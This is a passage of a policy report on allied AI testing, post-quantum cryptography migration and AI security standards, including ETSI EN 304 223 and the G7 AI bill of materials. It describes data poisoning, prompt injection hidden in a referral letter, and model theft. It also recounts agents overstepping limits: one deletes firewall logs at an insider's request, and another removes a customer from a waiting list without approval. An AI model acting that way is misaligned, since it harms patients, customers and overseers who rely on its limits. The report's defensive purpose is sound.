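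- **Technical work:** Their experts will regularly exchange findings on frontier capabilities, new risks and testing methods. The governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The governments plan to hold regular exchanges but only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, even though Canada had already helped to analyse the hacking tests that Britain and others ran in 2025. They want compatible standards to enable "recognition" of good security practices. This suggests a move towards mutual recognition, but neither country has promised to accept the other's test results.

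If the partnership works, a Canadian official could learn what British testers found in an unreleased model without waiting for a public report. The main advantage of bilateral agreements is that two governments that already share intelligence can arrange this much more easily than ten can. But the Five Eyes channels exclude France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the EU institutions, which make up more than half of the Network.

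### Access by invitation

In most countries, an institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The other members of the Network had to rely on what the British and Americans chose to tell them about a model that might have been able to attack their own computer networks.

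AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. By then Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public. If the company had chosen to release it, the institute could have warned ministers and the public but could not have stopped the company.

Funding is also unequal. The Star reports that the British institute has £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing, while the American centre has about $10 million for 2026. The British figure seems to be a total rather than one year's funding, so the real gap is smaller than it looks, but it is still large. The low American spending is odd, given that most of the leading developers are in the United States.

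*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines who did what in the three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from grading answers in the language exercise to writing ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but the paper found no record of it running a model in any of the three. The paper argues that taking part in an evaluation doesn't give a country the ability to conduct one, because others still control the computers, the access to models and the scoring rules.

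Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the published record doesn't show whether Kenya could have run the tests alone. But their distinction matters for any common standard, because if only two or three institutes can run the agreed test, the rest would accept those institutes' results without being able to check them.

Secrecy makes tests even harder to check. In a 2026 post for the Network, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons or ways to defeat a model's safeguards. Withholding it is sensible because publication could help attackers, and developers might train future models on the questions, which would make the scores meaningless. But outsiders can therefore check a test of copyright refusals far more easily than one about biological weapons.

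### Should testing stay apart from regulation?

Despite these limits, there are good reasons not to give the institutes legal powers. A company may be more willing to share an unreleased model with a laboratory that can't fine it. Keeping technical cooperation separate from regulation also helps to explain how the United States can remain in the Network while rejecting global governance of AI, since technical guidance, such as how to record a model's temperature setting, doesn't commit any country to a law.

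The tests are also changing too fast to write into legislation. If governments had put the 2025 finding on token budgets into law, they might now be requiring tests that underestimate the newest agents. Seah and colleagues said the main purpose of their exercise was to learn how to test agents, rather than to produce scores.

The EU's AI Office is a partial counterexample, because it belongs to a regulator and still ran the hacking tests alongside Britain and Australia. But it did so a year before the Commission could enforce the AI Act against frontier developers, so it is too early to say whether companies or other institutes will become more guarded.

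The argument for separation is stronger for the choice of tests than for access to models. A government could require developers to provide a model before release, let its institute choose and revise the tests, and leave any decision about release to a different body. The institute would then be unable to impose fines, but it wouldn't need developers' permission to test their models.

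## Two security standards that allied states did agree

In the late 1990s, Britain, Canada and several allies promised to accept each other's test results for firewalls, smart cards and other security products. Britain and Canada have so far not made the same promise for AI tests. Allied governments have also chosen the same replacements for the encryption that protects most internet traffic. That choice faced an early test in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

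### How the Common Criteria work

In the early 1990s the United States, Canada and a group of European countries each had their own rules for checking the security of computer products. A company that wanted to sell to both the American and German governments might have to pay for two evaluations of the same product. Six governments merged their rules into the Common Criteria, which they first published in 1996. Two years later, five of them (Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the United States) agreed to recognise each other's certificates. More than 30 countries now belong to this arrangement, which is not legally binding.

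The Common Criteria are a catalogue of possible security requirements. Governments and industry select the requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls, and set them out in a protection profile. The manufacturer then writes a security target, explaining how its own product meets the profile or, if there is no profile, what security it claims to offer.

Assurance levels, which run from EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thoroughly someone has checked those claims. At EAL1, testers mostly check that the security functions work as documented. At EAL4, they also study the design and some of the source code, and at EAL7 the developer must verify the design mathematically. A product with a high level doesn't necessarily have strong defences, because a manufacturer can have modest claims checked thoroughly.

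Private laboratories test the products. In each country that issues certificates, a national body licenses the laboratories, reviews their reports and decides whether to certify each product. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient, so the national body's review matters a lot.

Before a country can issue certificates that the others will recognise, experts from other member countries watch it certify a real product, and they reassess it about every five years. A country can also join without issuing certificates. Britain, one of the founders, stopped issuing them in 2019 and now relies on other countries' certificates.

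### One firewall, two countries

Suppose a company in Ottawa makes a firewall and wants to sell it to an American military agency. It starts with the international protection profile for network devices, which requires, among other things, that a device check the digital signature on a software update before installing it. The company writes a security target that covers all the requirements, and hires a laboratory licensed by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

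The laboratory follows test instructions that come with the profile. Its staff try to install an altered update, an unsigned update and an update with an invalid signature, and the firewall has to reject all three. They run similar checks on logins, logs and encrypted connections, and search for publicly known flaws. The Canadian Centre reviews the results and issues a certificate for that version of the firewall, set up as it was tested.

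The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs the American scheme, then confirms that the certificate covers a profile it has approved and adds the firewall to its list. No American laboratory repeats the tests. US policy directs agencies to choose from this list when buying commercial security products for national security systems, so being listed can win the company a sale. The buying agency may still set further requirements, and the arrangement lets a government decline to recognise a certificate when the product would protect classified information.

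A Common Criteria certificate is useful evidence of security, but certified products can still have flaws. In 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated weak encryption keys, although the chips had passed evaluations at high assurance levels. Estonia used the chips in its national identity cards and had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 of them.

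### Why the arrangement shrank in 2014

Until 2014, members recognised certificates up to EAL4 for almost any product, including those tested only against the manufacturer's own security target. Two products with the same level could therefore have passed very different tests. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 against a profile that assumed a well-managed workplace without hostile users, an assumption that did not suit computers connected to the internet. Evaluations were also slow and expensive, and at the higher levels they depended heavily on individual testers' judgement.

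In the 2014 revision, the members agreed to recognise certificates up to EAL4 where the laboratory had used a collaborative protection profile, and only up to EAL2 otherwise. An international group of governments, laboratories and manufacturers writes each profile and its tests. If Germany certifies a product at EAL4 and no such profile exists for it, Japan has to recognise the result only up to EAL2.

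Governments gave up some recognition so that they would know more clearly what they were recognising. This disadvantages manufacturers of unusual or very secure products, who may get little credit abroad for careful testing at home. European countries had long recognised each other's certificates for smart cards and similar devices at much higher levels, under a smaller agreement of their own.

The EU has since turned that cooperation into law. Its scheme, the EUCC, has applied since 27 February 2025 and is replacing its members' national schemes. It still uses the Common Criteria but grades products as "substantial" or "high", mainly according to how capable an attacker they can resist. A certificate issued in one EU country is valid in all the others. A non-EU country that wants to issue certificates under the scheme must sign an agreement with the EU. A manufacturer that sells on both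 sides of the Atlantic can reuse much of its testing but must satisfy two sets of rules.

### A public contest for new encryption

The firewall depends on a digital signature to tell a genuine update from a forged one. Most such signatures use RSA or elliptic curves, two forms of public-key cryptography. The same mathematics lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can find the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could find them efficiently and could also break elliptic-curve cryptography.

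Nobody has built a quantum computer that can break current encryption, but a spy can store encrypted messages today and read them once one exists. In December 2016 NIST asked cryptographers around the world to propose replacements that would resist both quantum and ordinary computers. It received 82 submissions from 25 countries, published the eligible ones and invited anyone to try to break them.

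Some of the attacks worked. In early 2022 Ward Beullens, a Belgian cryptographer, broke Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer two researchers in Leuven needed about an hour on a single processor core to break SIKE, which NIST was still considering as a backup. Both schemes had survived years of expert scrutiny, so a committee working in private could easily have standardised either one.

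NIST issued its first three standards on 13 August 2024, a date also given in eSecurity Planet's *G7 Urges Organizations to Start Post-Quantum Migration Now* (2026). Computers use ML-KEM to agree on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA to sign. In simplified form, ML-KEM relies on the difficulty of solving equations with small errors in them:

b = As + e (mod 3329)

An attacker can see A, a table of numbers, and b, the result. The attacker wants to find s, the secret, but doesn't know e, a list of small random errors. ("Mod 3329" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 3329.) A student could find s with ordinary algebra if there were no errors, but with them there is no known practical way to do it at the sizes NIST chose, even with a quantum computer. This type of problem is part of lattice cryptography.

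Allies had reason to be wary of an American standard. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator that the NSA had helped write, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested the NSA had planted a back door in it. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. With the open contest, other governments could ask their own cryptographers to attack the candidates instead of taking NIST's word. Foreign cryptographers had also helped design some of the candidates, including ML-KEM, whose team worked mostly in Europe.

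### The same algorithms, with different deadlines

In its roadmap for the federal government, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) credits NIST with having worked globally with experts to standardise the new algorithms. Britain, Australia and EU countries have also built their plans around them. Each set its own timetable:

| | Planning | Most important systems | Remaining systems |
|---|---|---|---|
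| United States (civilian agencies) | Guidance for agencies due in September 2026 | End of 2030 for agreeing keys; end of 2031 for signatures | 2035 in a 2024 draft, which NIST plans to tighten |
| United Kingdom | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2035 |
| European Union | National roadmaps by end of 2026 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
| Canada (federal government) | April 2026 | End of 2031 | End of 2035 |
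| Australia | End of 2026 | Work under way by end of 2028 | End of 2030 |

The American dates for important systems come from a White House executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). The British dates come from the NCSC's *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*. Da Pieve (2026), presenting the EU roadmap for the Commission, lists water, energy, health care, finance and transport among the critical infrastructure that should move to post-quantum cryptography by 2030.

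Australia wants to finish replacing its old encryption five years before Britain does. Their computers can still communicate, because a browser and a website select an encryption method that both support. But if either hasn't upgraded, they may fall back on the old encryption, so a country that upgrades early is still exposed through its slower partners.

Allied states also differ over the algorithms. The French and German agencies favour hybrid schemes, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both, while the NSA does not require them. Australia plans to stop approving the medium-strength version of ML-KEM after 2030 and require the strongest. South Korea, an American ally, held its own contest and chose four other algorithms in January 2025. The White House has told the State Department to encourage foreign governments to adopt NIST's algorithms.

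The US government is also using its purchasing power at home. The June order requires officials to propose, by 19 December 2026, a rule that would make certain federal contractors follow NIST's cryptographic standards by the end of 2030. A software company that sells to both the US government and European banks would then have a commercial reason to upgrade its product for both, even if the banks had not asked.

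### What the G7 added

The choice of algorithms was already settled when the G7's cyber agencies wrote about the migration to post-quantum cryptography. Canada led the negotiations during its 2025 presidency, according to ANSSI's *G7 Cybersecurity Working Group Statement on preparing for a post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026), published on 1 June. Agencies from all seven countries signed the statement, and the European Commission collaborated on it.

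The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wrote the statement for technical managers at medium-sized and large organisations. The group advises them to make a board member accountable, list every place where they use cryptography, and ask suppliers about their plans. It then recommends that they decide what to upgrade first by considering how much harm a leak would do, how long the data must stay secret, how exposed it is, and how long the upgrade will take.

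If data must stay secret for x years and upgrading the encryption takes y years, an organisation is already late when someone will be able to break the old encryption in less than x + y years. A hospital whose records must stay private for 25 years and whose systems take seven years to replace needs the old encryption to remain secure for another 32 years.

The group promises "practical advice", but then states that the document is not intended as a source of cybersecurity advice "or any other kind of advice". It sets no common deadline and defers to national rules. It also tells managers that a "relatively long timeframe" is an advantage of this migration, although the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group had declared days earlier that organisations should delay no longer.

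Two other G7 texts are similar. In January, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026) published a roadmap for the financial sector that sets no regulatory expectations. It suggests moving critical systems between 2030 and 2032 and the whole sector by 2035, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). In September, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era* (2026) urged governments and organisations to start as soon as possible. These texts help to spread an existing standard, and a bank with offices in several G7 countries can plan one upgrade instead of a separate one for each country. They would have been much less useful if NIST had not already done the difficult work of developing the standard.

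### The disclosure of December 2026

On 2 December, three US agencies disclosed in a joint statement on the NSA website that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of national security systems that day to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Operators were also to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites widely use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

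Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves three days later. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, well before any deadline in the table.

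Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called the discovery new and valid but would not identify the algorithms, and said questions about who had made it were "for NSA". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

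The British agency didn't change its deadlines, but Whitehouse warned organisations that they "aren't optional." About 70 percent of UK internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, he said, and many people will get the rest through automatic updates. The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the risk was serious but not imminent, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

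Having a standard ready made the response much easier, because officials in Washington and London could tell organisations to do sooner what they already planned to do. If the allies had still been arguing about algorithms, they would have had to choose replacements in a hurry, possibly without being able to tell their own cryptographers what was wrong with the old ones.

Some luck was also involved. NIST had chosen the new algorithms mainly to resist quantum computers, and the companies say these rely on different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. The next discovery might affect lattices, and the allies would then all be vulnerable because they chose the same approach. Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography on 30 November. Outside cryptographers judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use, and NIST (2026) said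 it remained confident in its standards. NIST had also standardised SLH-DSA, which does not rely on lattices, in case lattice cryptography failed.

The secrecy was harder to reconcile with how the standards were developed. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Soghoian, a security researcher, complains that NIST published only one short statement, named no affected algorithms and did not seem to address the private findings. Other experts tried to guess which algorithms were affected from the NSA's list of methods to remove. Soghoian worries that a rushed upgrade could be costly and take important systems offline. It was reasonable to withhold details of an attack that others might use, but organisations could not decide what to replace first without knowing what was affected.

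Britain's briefing also depended on an intelligence relationship that many democracies don't have. The companies' statement mentions only the American government, and the number of other allies that received a private warning is not public. A country without such a relationship could adopt the same standard as Britain and still be among the last to learn that it needed to hurry.

### Which conditions do frontier models meet?

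An encryption algorithm is easy to test in the sense that anyone can have a copy. Researchers in Leuven did not need NIST's permission to break SIKE, and the laboratory in Ottawa can buy another firewall of the same version. But outsiders usually need the developer's consent to test an unreleased frontier model, and a new model may replace it within months.

The equipment around a model is a better candidate for Common Criteria certification. Governments could write a protection profile for servers that hold model weights, with tests for encrypted storage, access logs and limits on how fast data can leave. Some of the hardware needed to protect encryption keys is already certified. But a thief could still bribe an employee, and the certificates cover only products, so an audit of the developer would have to cover hiring, access rights and insider threats.

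Parts of a trusted technical host already exist. NIST has experience from running the encryption contest and is the parent agency of the American AI institute, while the British institute has more money and early access to some models. But work on dangerous capabilities would resemble December's disclosure more than the contest, because much of the evidence would be secret.

Governments can use their purchasing power to promote security standards for frontier models, though this works less well than it does for firewalls. An agency that rejects an uncertified firewall can buy one from a competitor. Frontier models come from only a few suppliers, most of them American, so if several governments rejected every uncertified model, they might lose access to the best tools for defending their networks. They could still make good security a condition of large contracts, particularly if the United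 States joined them. Developers would benefit in return if a single evaluation gave them access to several markets, as it does for firewall makers.

Of the conditions for agreeing a standard, time is the one most lacking for frontier models. NIST took nearly eight years to get from its call for proposals to its first standards, and governments then allowed at least six more for the migration. AISI spent five months building a test network that GPT-6.2 Astra beat in every run. A threshold for hacking ability could be out of date before a standards committee finished its first draft.

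Requirements for locks, logs and encrypted storage go out of date more slowly. Governments could begin by accepting each other's inspections of how developers protect model weights, while each country judges for itself how dangerous a model is. The members of the Common Criteria made a similar choice in 2014, when they limited full recognition to products whose tests they had agreed on.

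## Shared rules for securing AI systems

Allied cyber agencies have been writing security rules for AI since 2023. They began with joint advice, part of which became a formal European standard in December 2025. American agencies helped write most of the joint documents, including three from May 2026, three months after the US delegation in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI. The rules mainly protect AI systems against attackers and offer much less protection against a model that is dangerous in itself.

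### Four ways to attack an AI system

Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that tells patients how to prepare for operations. An attacker could slip false conversations into a public dataset used to train it, which might teach it to tell patients that they can eat before an anaesthetic. This is called data poisoning, and it is hard to find afterwards because the finished model contains no faulty line of code.

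An attacker could also tamper with a component. Developers assemble AI systems from models, software libraries and tools that other people made. Anyone who alters one of these, or publishes a malicious one under a similar name, can affect every product that includes it. An attacker who steals a model's weights gets a private copy to study and misuse.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an uploaded letter. Models can't reliably distinguish these hidden instructions from their users' instructions, so a sentence in white type at the bottom of a referral letter might get a chatbot to reveal another patient's appointments.

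### Advice that 18 countries endorsed

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development on 27 November 2023, less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit. The NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists endorsing agencies from 18 countries, including the whole G7, Chile, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea. China, India and Brazil signed the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the list.

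The Guidelines cover four stages of a system's life. During design, developers should work out who might attack the system and how. During development, they should check their suppliers and document their models and data. When they deploy the system, they should protect the servers it runs on and plan for incidents. Afterwards, they should monitor it and install updates. The NCSC aimed this advice mainly at companies that build products on a model, including models that somebody else hosts.

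A company that ignored the Guidelines broke no rule, and the agencies had promised only their support for the text. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the US homeland security secretary, overstated the obligation when he called the Guidelines a "historic agreement that developers must invest in".

Later joint documents dealt with narrower subjects. In May 2025, American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies advised organisations on protecting the data behind AI systems. In December, a larger group covered AI in the control systems of places such as power stations and waterworks.

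The Five Eyes agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) on 1 May 2026. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on AI agents. The agencies sort the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, insecure design, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread between connected parts, and difficulty in tracing who or what caused an action.

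In one of their scenarios, a company uses an agent to install software updates and lets it change files almost anywhere. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider has no permission to delete those logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them along with the evidence of whatever the insider does next.

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and only the permissions its task requires, and preventing it from changing those permissions. They also recommend having a person approve high-stakes actions and keeping logs where agents can't alter them. Such logs would have been enough to defeat the insider in the scenario.

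Their strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Yet they first note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. An organisation that took the advice literally would have to withdraw agents from much of that work.

It is also hard to tell in advance which tasks are low-risk. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user had asked for, without the user's explicit approval, and then could not undo the change. Even when a task sounds harmless, such as managing a booking, a company has to judge the risk by what the agent can do as well as by what it is asked to do.

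### How a British code became a European standard

In 2024, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed turning the international advice into a code of practice, then using the code as the basis for a global standard. DSIT published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code is voluntary, but it uses the language of standards bodies, with "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

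DSIT received 123 responses to its consultation, and 80 percent supported the plan. Most came from organisations that had chosen to take part, so the result is weak evidence of how many companies would follow the code. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* reports that respondents often asked for more help putting the code into practice, and the department commissioned an implementation guide.

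ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. After national standards bodies voted on the text, ETSI adopted it as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December. Those bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. A code written in London after Britain left the EU thus became a national standard in EU countries. Britain plans to update the code to match, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026).

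ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025) contains 13 principles in five phases:

| Phase | Principles | One of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Train staff; 2. Design for security; 3. Assess threats; 4. Enable human responsibility | Give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems |
| Development | 5. Track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test | Keep an inventory of assets and how they depend on each other |
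| Deployment | 10. Inform and support users | Tell users how the operator will use and store their data |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates; 12. Monitor behaviour | Log what the system and its users do |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Securely delete the data when retiring a system |

The standard divides the work among several roles. If a software company adapts a model to make the hospital's chatbot, it is a *developer*. It has to test the product's security before release and tell the hospital about any threats it can't remove. The hospital is a *system operator*, so it has to run its own tests before patients use the chatbot, and it has to pass warnings on to them. It is probably also a *data custodian*, because it controls who may use the patient records. Patients and staff are *end-users*, who have very few duties. Because the software company and the hospital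 both have to test the product, it is harder for either to assume that the other has done it.

The 13 principles expand into 72 provisions, of which 49 contain a "shall" and 23 are only recommendations. The recommendations include hiring independent security testers and most of the provisions on human oversight.

EN 304 223 is a technical standard, but only one of its provisions mentions model weights. Where weights "could be confidential", it requires developers to "put proportionate protections in place". On the theft of weights, this is hardly more precise than the AI Act's requirement for "adequate" security. The standard's implementation guide gives examples, but a company can treat them as advice.

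### Checking a company against the standard

Hall, in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, writes for DSIT that the standard translates principles into "clear, testable requirements". That is true of some requirements, such as the one that developers publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they supply. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. An assessor can calculate the hash of a hospital's copy of a component, compare it with the published one, and know within minutes whether the files match.

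Other requirements leave most decisions to the assessor. Developers must design systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks", but the standard doesn't specify which attacks to test, how many attempts to make or what pass rate to require. Those choices can determine the result, as the AI institutes found when they tested the same models in different ways.

ETSI's planned companion document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK. That month ETSI (2026) also launched a method for assessing AI systems continuously and automatically, because a single audit can't keep up with a system that changes through updates and retraining. Common Criteria certificates can't keep up with such changes either.

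EN 304 223 does not require an outside assessment. A hospital could still ask for one in its contract, but it would then need to agree with the supplier on how to test the vaguer provisions.

### Where ISO and the AI Act fit in

ISO/IEC (2026) published a standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 27090, on 14 October. It gives guidance on threats such as data poisoning and model theft, according to ISO27001security, a website for security practitioners (*ISO/IEC 27090*). A company can use it to decide what to protect, while EN 304 223 sets requirements that an auditor can check.

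Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, and ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* criticized how long it was taking. DSIT and ETSI went from a public consultation to a European standard in about 19 months. They started from advice that the cyber agencies had already endorsed, and they needed approval from fewer countries.

ETSI notes in EN 304 223 that developers can be "providers" under the AI Act and system operators can be "deployers", which helps a company compare its duties under both. According to the NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, British officials wanted the upgrade from specification to standard to align it with the Act. But Estonia's standards body lists no EU directive or regulation linked to the standard, and meeting it still gives a company no presumption of compliance with the Act.

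CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for high-risk systems, including one on cybersecurity. The draft, prEN 18282, was open for comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026. It is organised by type of attack, with separate clauses for data poisoning, for example, on preventing, detecting, responding to and resolving an attack, and on limiting the damage. It also has a chapter on testing, with a clause on acceptance criteria. To make up for delays, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had decided that such drafts could skip the final vote if the comment stage went well.

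A chatbot that only explains how to prepare for surgery probably isn't high-risk under the Act. If a hospital used it to decide which emergency patients to see first, it would be high-risk, and the supplier would have two European texts on AI security to consider.

### The G7's ingredient list for AI

The G7 cyber agencies have gone into most detail on what an AI system contains. In June 2025 they published a first outline of a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the SBOM as a way to make the supply chain more transparent. Experts led by Germany and Italy then worked on the contents from August 2025 to February 2026. In mid-May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the result as *Minimum Elements*.

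The agencies agreed on 50 fields in seven groups. These are in addition to the fields in an ordinary SBOM, since an AI system is also software. In the example below, the fictional company Aldermoor has built the hospital's chatbot, WardGuide, on an open model called Corvid.

| Group | What it records | Some entries for WardGuide |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10 fields) | The list itself | Author: Aldermoor; version 1.4.0; updated 3 November 2026; generated after the build; digitally signed |
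| System (9) | The whole product, its parts and its use | WardGuide 2.3; one model, a leaflet database and a read-only link to the booking system; questions stay on the hospital's servers; for advice before operations |
| Models (13) | Each model's identity, origin, training and licence | Corvid 2, made by Northlight; 8 billion parameters; fine-tuned by Aldermoor; open weights; hash 7c1e… |
| Datasets (10) | The source, content and sensitivity of data | ClinicTalk 4; 60,000 conversations from public health forums; used for fine-tuning; no hospital records; hash a93f… |
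| Infrastructure (2) | What the system runs on | Quickhost 1.8 and its software libraries; link to a separate hardware list |
| Security (4) | Protections, certificates and known flaws | Filter for hidden instructions; staff access by role; ISO 27001 certificate; link to Northlight's list of flaws |
| Performance (2) | Security and operating measures | Blocked 470 of 500 test injections; available 99.8 percent of the time |

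On 10 November, researchers announce that someone inserted false advice about fasting into the dataset ClinicTalk 4. The hospital's security software searches the lists for all its AI products and finds the dataset under WardGuide. The hash matches that of the poisoned file, so Aldermoor trained WardGuide on the poisoned version. The hospital can see from the system fields that WardGuide advises patients before operations. It switches the chatbot off, directs patients to the printed leaflets and calls Aldermoor, which searches its own records for other products trained on the same file.

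Without the list, the hospital would have to ask every supplier whether it had used ClinicTalk, and some suppliers would have to ask their own suppliers. This can be slow even for ordinary software. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component found in thousands of products, and one US government department spent 33,000 hours responding.

The match doesn't prove that WardGuide learned the false advice. Aldermoor would have to test the model with many differently worded questions about fasting, and probably retrain it on clean data. The search would also have missed WardGuide if Aldermoor had added the dataset in October and forgotten to update the list.

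The scheme is less useful for closed frontier models than for open models. If Aldermoor had rented a closed model over the internet, neither it nor the hospital would have a file of weights to hash. Under the G7 guidance, whoever compiles the list should then enter "unknown". The model's developer could supply the hash, but the hospital couldn't check that the same file was being used to answer its patients.

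### What the list leaves voluntary

The G7 agencies state that their minimum elements are "not mandatory" and do not create "requirements, standards, or legislation". They did not choose a file format or appoint anyone to check the entries, and for many fields a link to existing documents is enough. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts the list with the AI Act's binding duties, though the law firm thinks the list could help companies meet some of those duties.

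The agencies also considered a field for how much a system can decide on its own. They agreed that this mattered for security, particularly with AI agents, because it would help show how much damage a compromised system could do. An agent that can cancel operations, for example, is far more dangerous in an attacker's hands than WardGuide, which can only read the booking system. But they left the field out, explaining that jurisdictions might deal with autonomy differently, "including through safety requirements".

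That omission is a fair guide to where the group's agreement ends. A model's hash means the same thing in the US and the EU, but the seven governments disagree on regulatory questions such as how much freedom an AI system should have.

A larger group, including India's cyber agency, updated the minimum fields for ordinary SBOMs on 29 July 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* says that these fields apply to AI software and to services used over the internet, and that organisations should produce SBOMs and request them from suppliers. Customer requests may also do more than the G7 text to spread the AI version, because a supplier that wants a hospital's business can hardly refuse to provide one if the contract requires it.

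### The declaration of 27 May 2026

Two weeks after the list came out, the G7 cyber agencies, with the United States taking part, met in Paris and issued a declaration on risks to and from advanced AI.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group named model poisoning, compromised suppliers and stolen data as risks to AI. It suggested that "regulation, policies or guidance" could reduce these risks "as appropriate". That qualifier allows the EU to pass laws and the United States to publish advice, both in line with the declaration.

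The agencies warned that attackers were already using language models and would automate more of their work. They responded with mostly conventional advice to apply basic security measures everywhere, write safer software, and patch the most critical flaws first. They also said technology vendors should make products secure by design, so that small businesses don't have to bear the cost of securing them.

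This is sensible advice for the organisations under attack, but the agencies asked nothing of the developers whose models were getting better at hacking. They did not propose testing models before release or restricting who can use them, although Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step attack the month before. The European Commission (2026) welcomed the declaration as an important step towards stronger collective defences.

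The declaration shows that American officials were still willing to endorse a joint text on AI risks less than three weeks before the Evian summit. It helped that the text came from security specialists, created no duties and treated the risks as a cybersecurity issue.

### Uptake, cost and secrecy

Evidence that companies follow these rules is still thin. National standards bodies adopt European standards almost automatically, so adoption shows very little about what companies do. OpenRegTech's *G7 SBOM for AI*, an open project, has translated the G7 list into a form that software can process, but it is only at version 0.1.0. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity* reports that participants from government, industry and universities at a workshop on the British code shared an interest in aligning the rules, but this doesn't show that developers have changed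 practices such as how they store model weights.

Cost is likely to be a bigger obstacle for a hospital than for a frontier developer. EN 304 223 lets system operators consider the cost of a security measure. It also requires them to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, but doesn't specify which evaluations. A hospital with a small IT team might have to hire a consultant to do this. It would be much cheaper for the supplier to run one evaluation and share results that every customer could check, but the standard only recommends that developers share their results.

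Developers also want to protect their secrets. The G7 list can include the sources of training data, how the developer collected them and technical details of the training, all of which competitors would like to know. Linking to public documents protects these secrets but can leave readers as poorly informed as the links in Anthropic's first Hiroshima report did. A fuller list might also help an attacker find products with a known flaw. The simplest solution is to give customers the full list in confidence and publish a shorter one, so that the hospital learns what it needs to know about ClinicTalk without Aldermoor's competitors seeing the full list.

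Another risk is that nobody reads the lists. The G7 agencies acknowledge that an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself and has to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners. WardGuide's list was useful because the hospital's software searched it on the day of the announcement. The list would have satisfied the contract but given no protection if it had been a PDF in the purchasing department's files.

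### A secure model can still be dangerous

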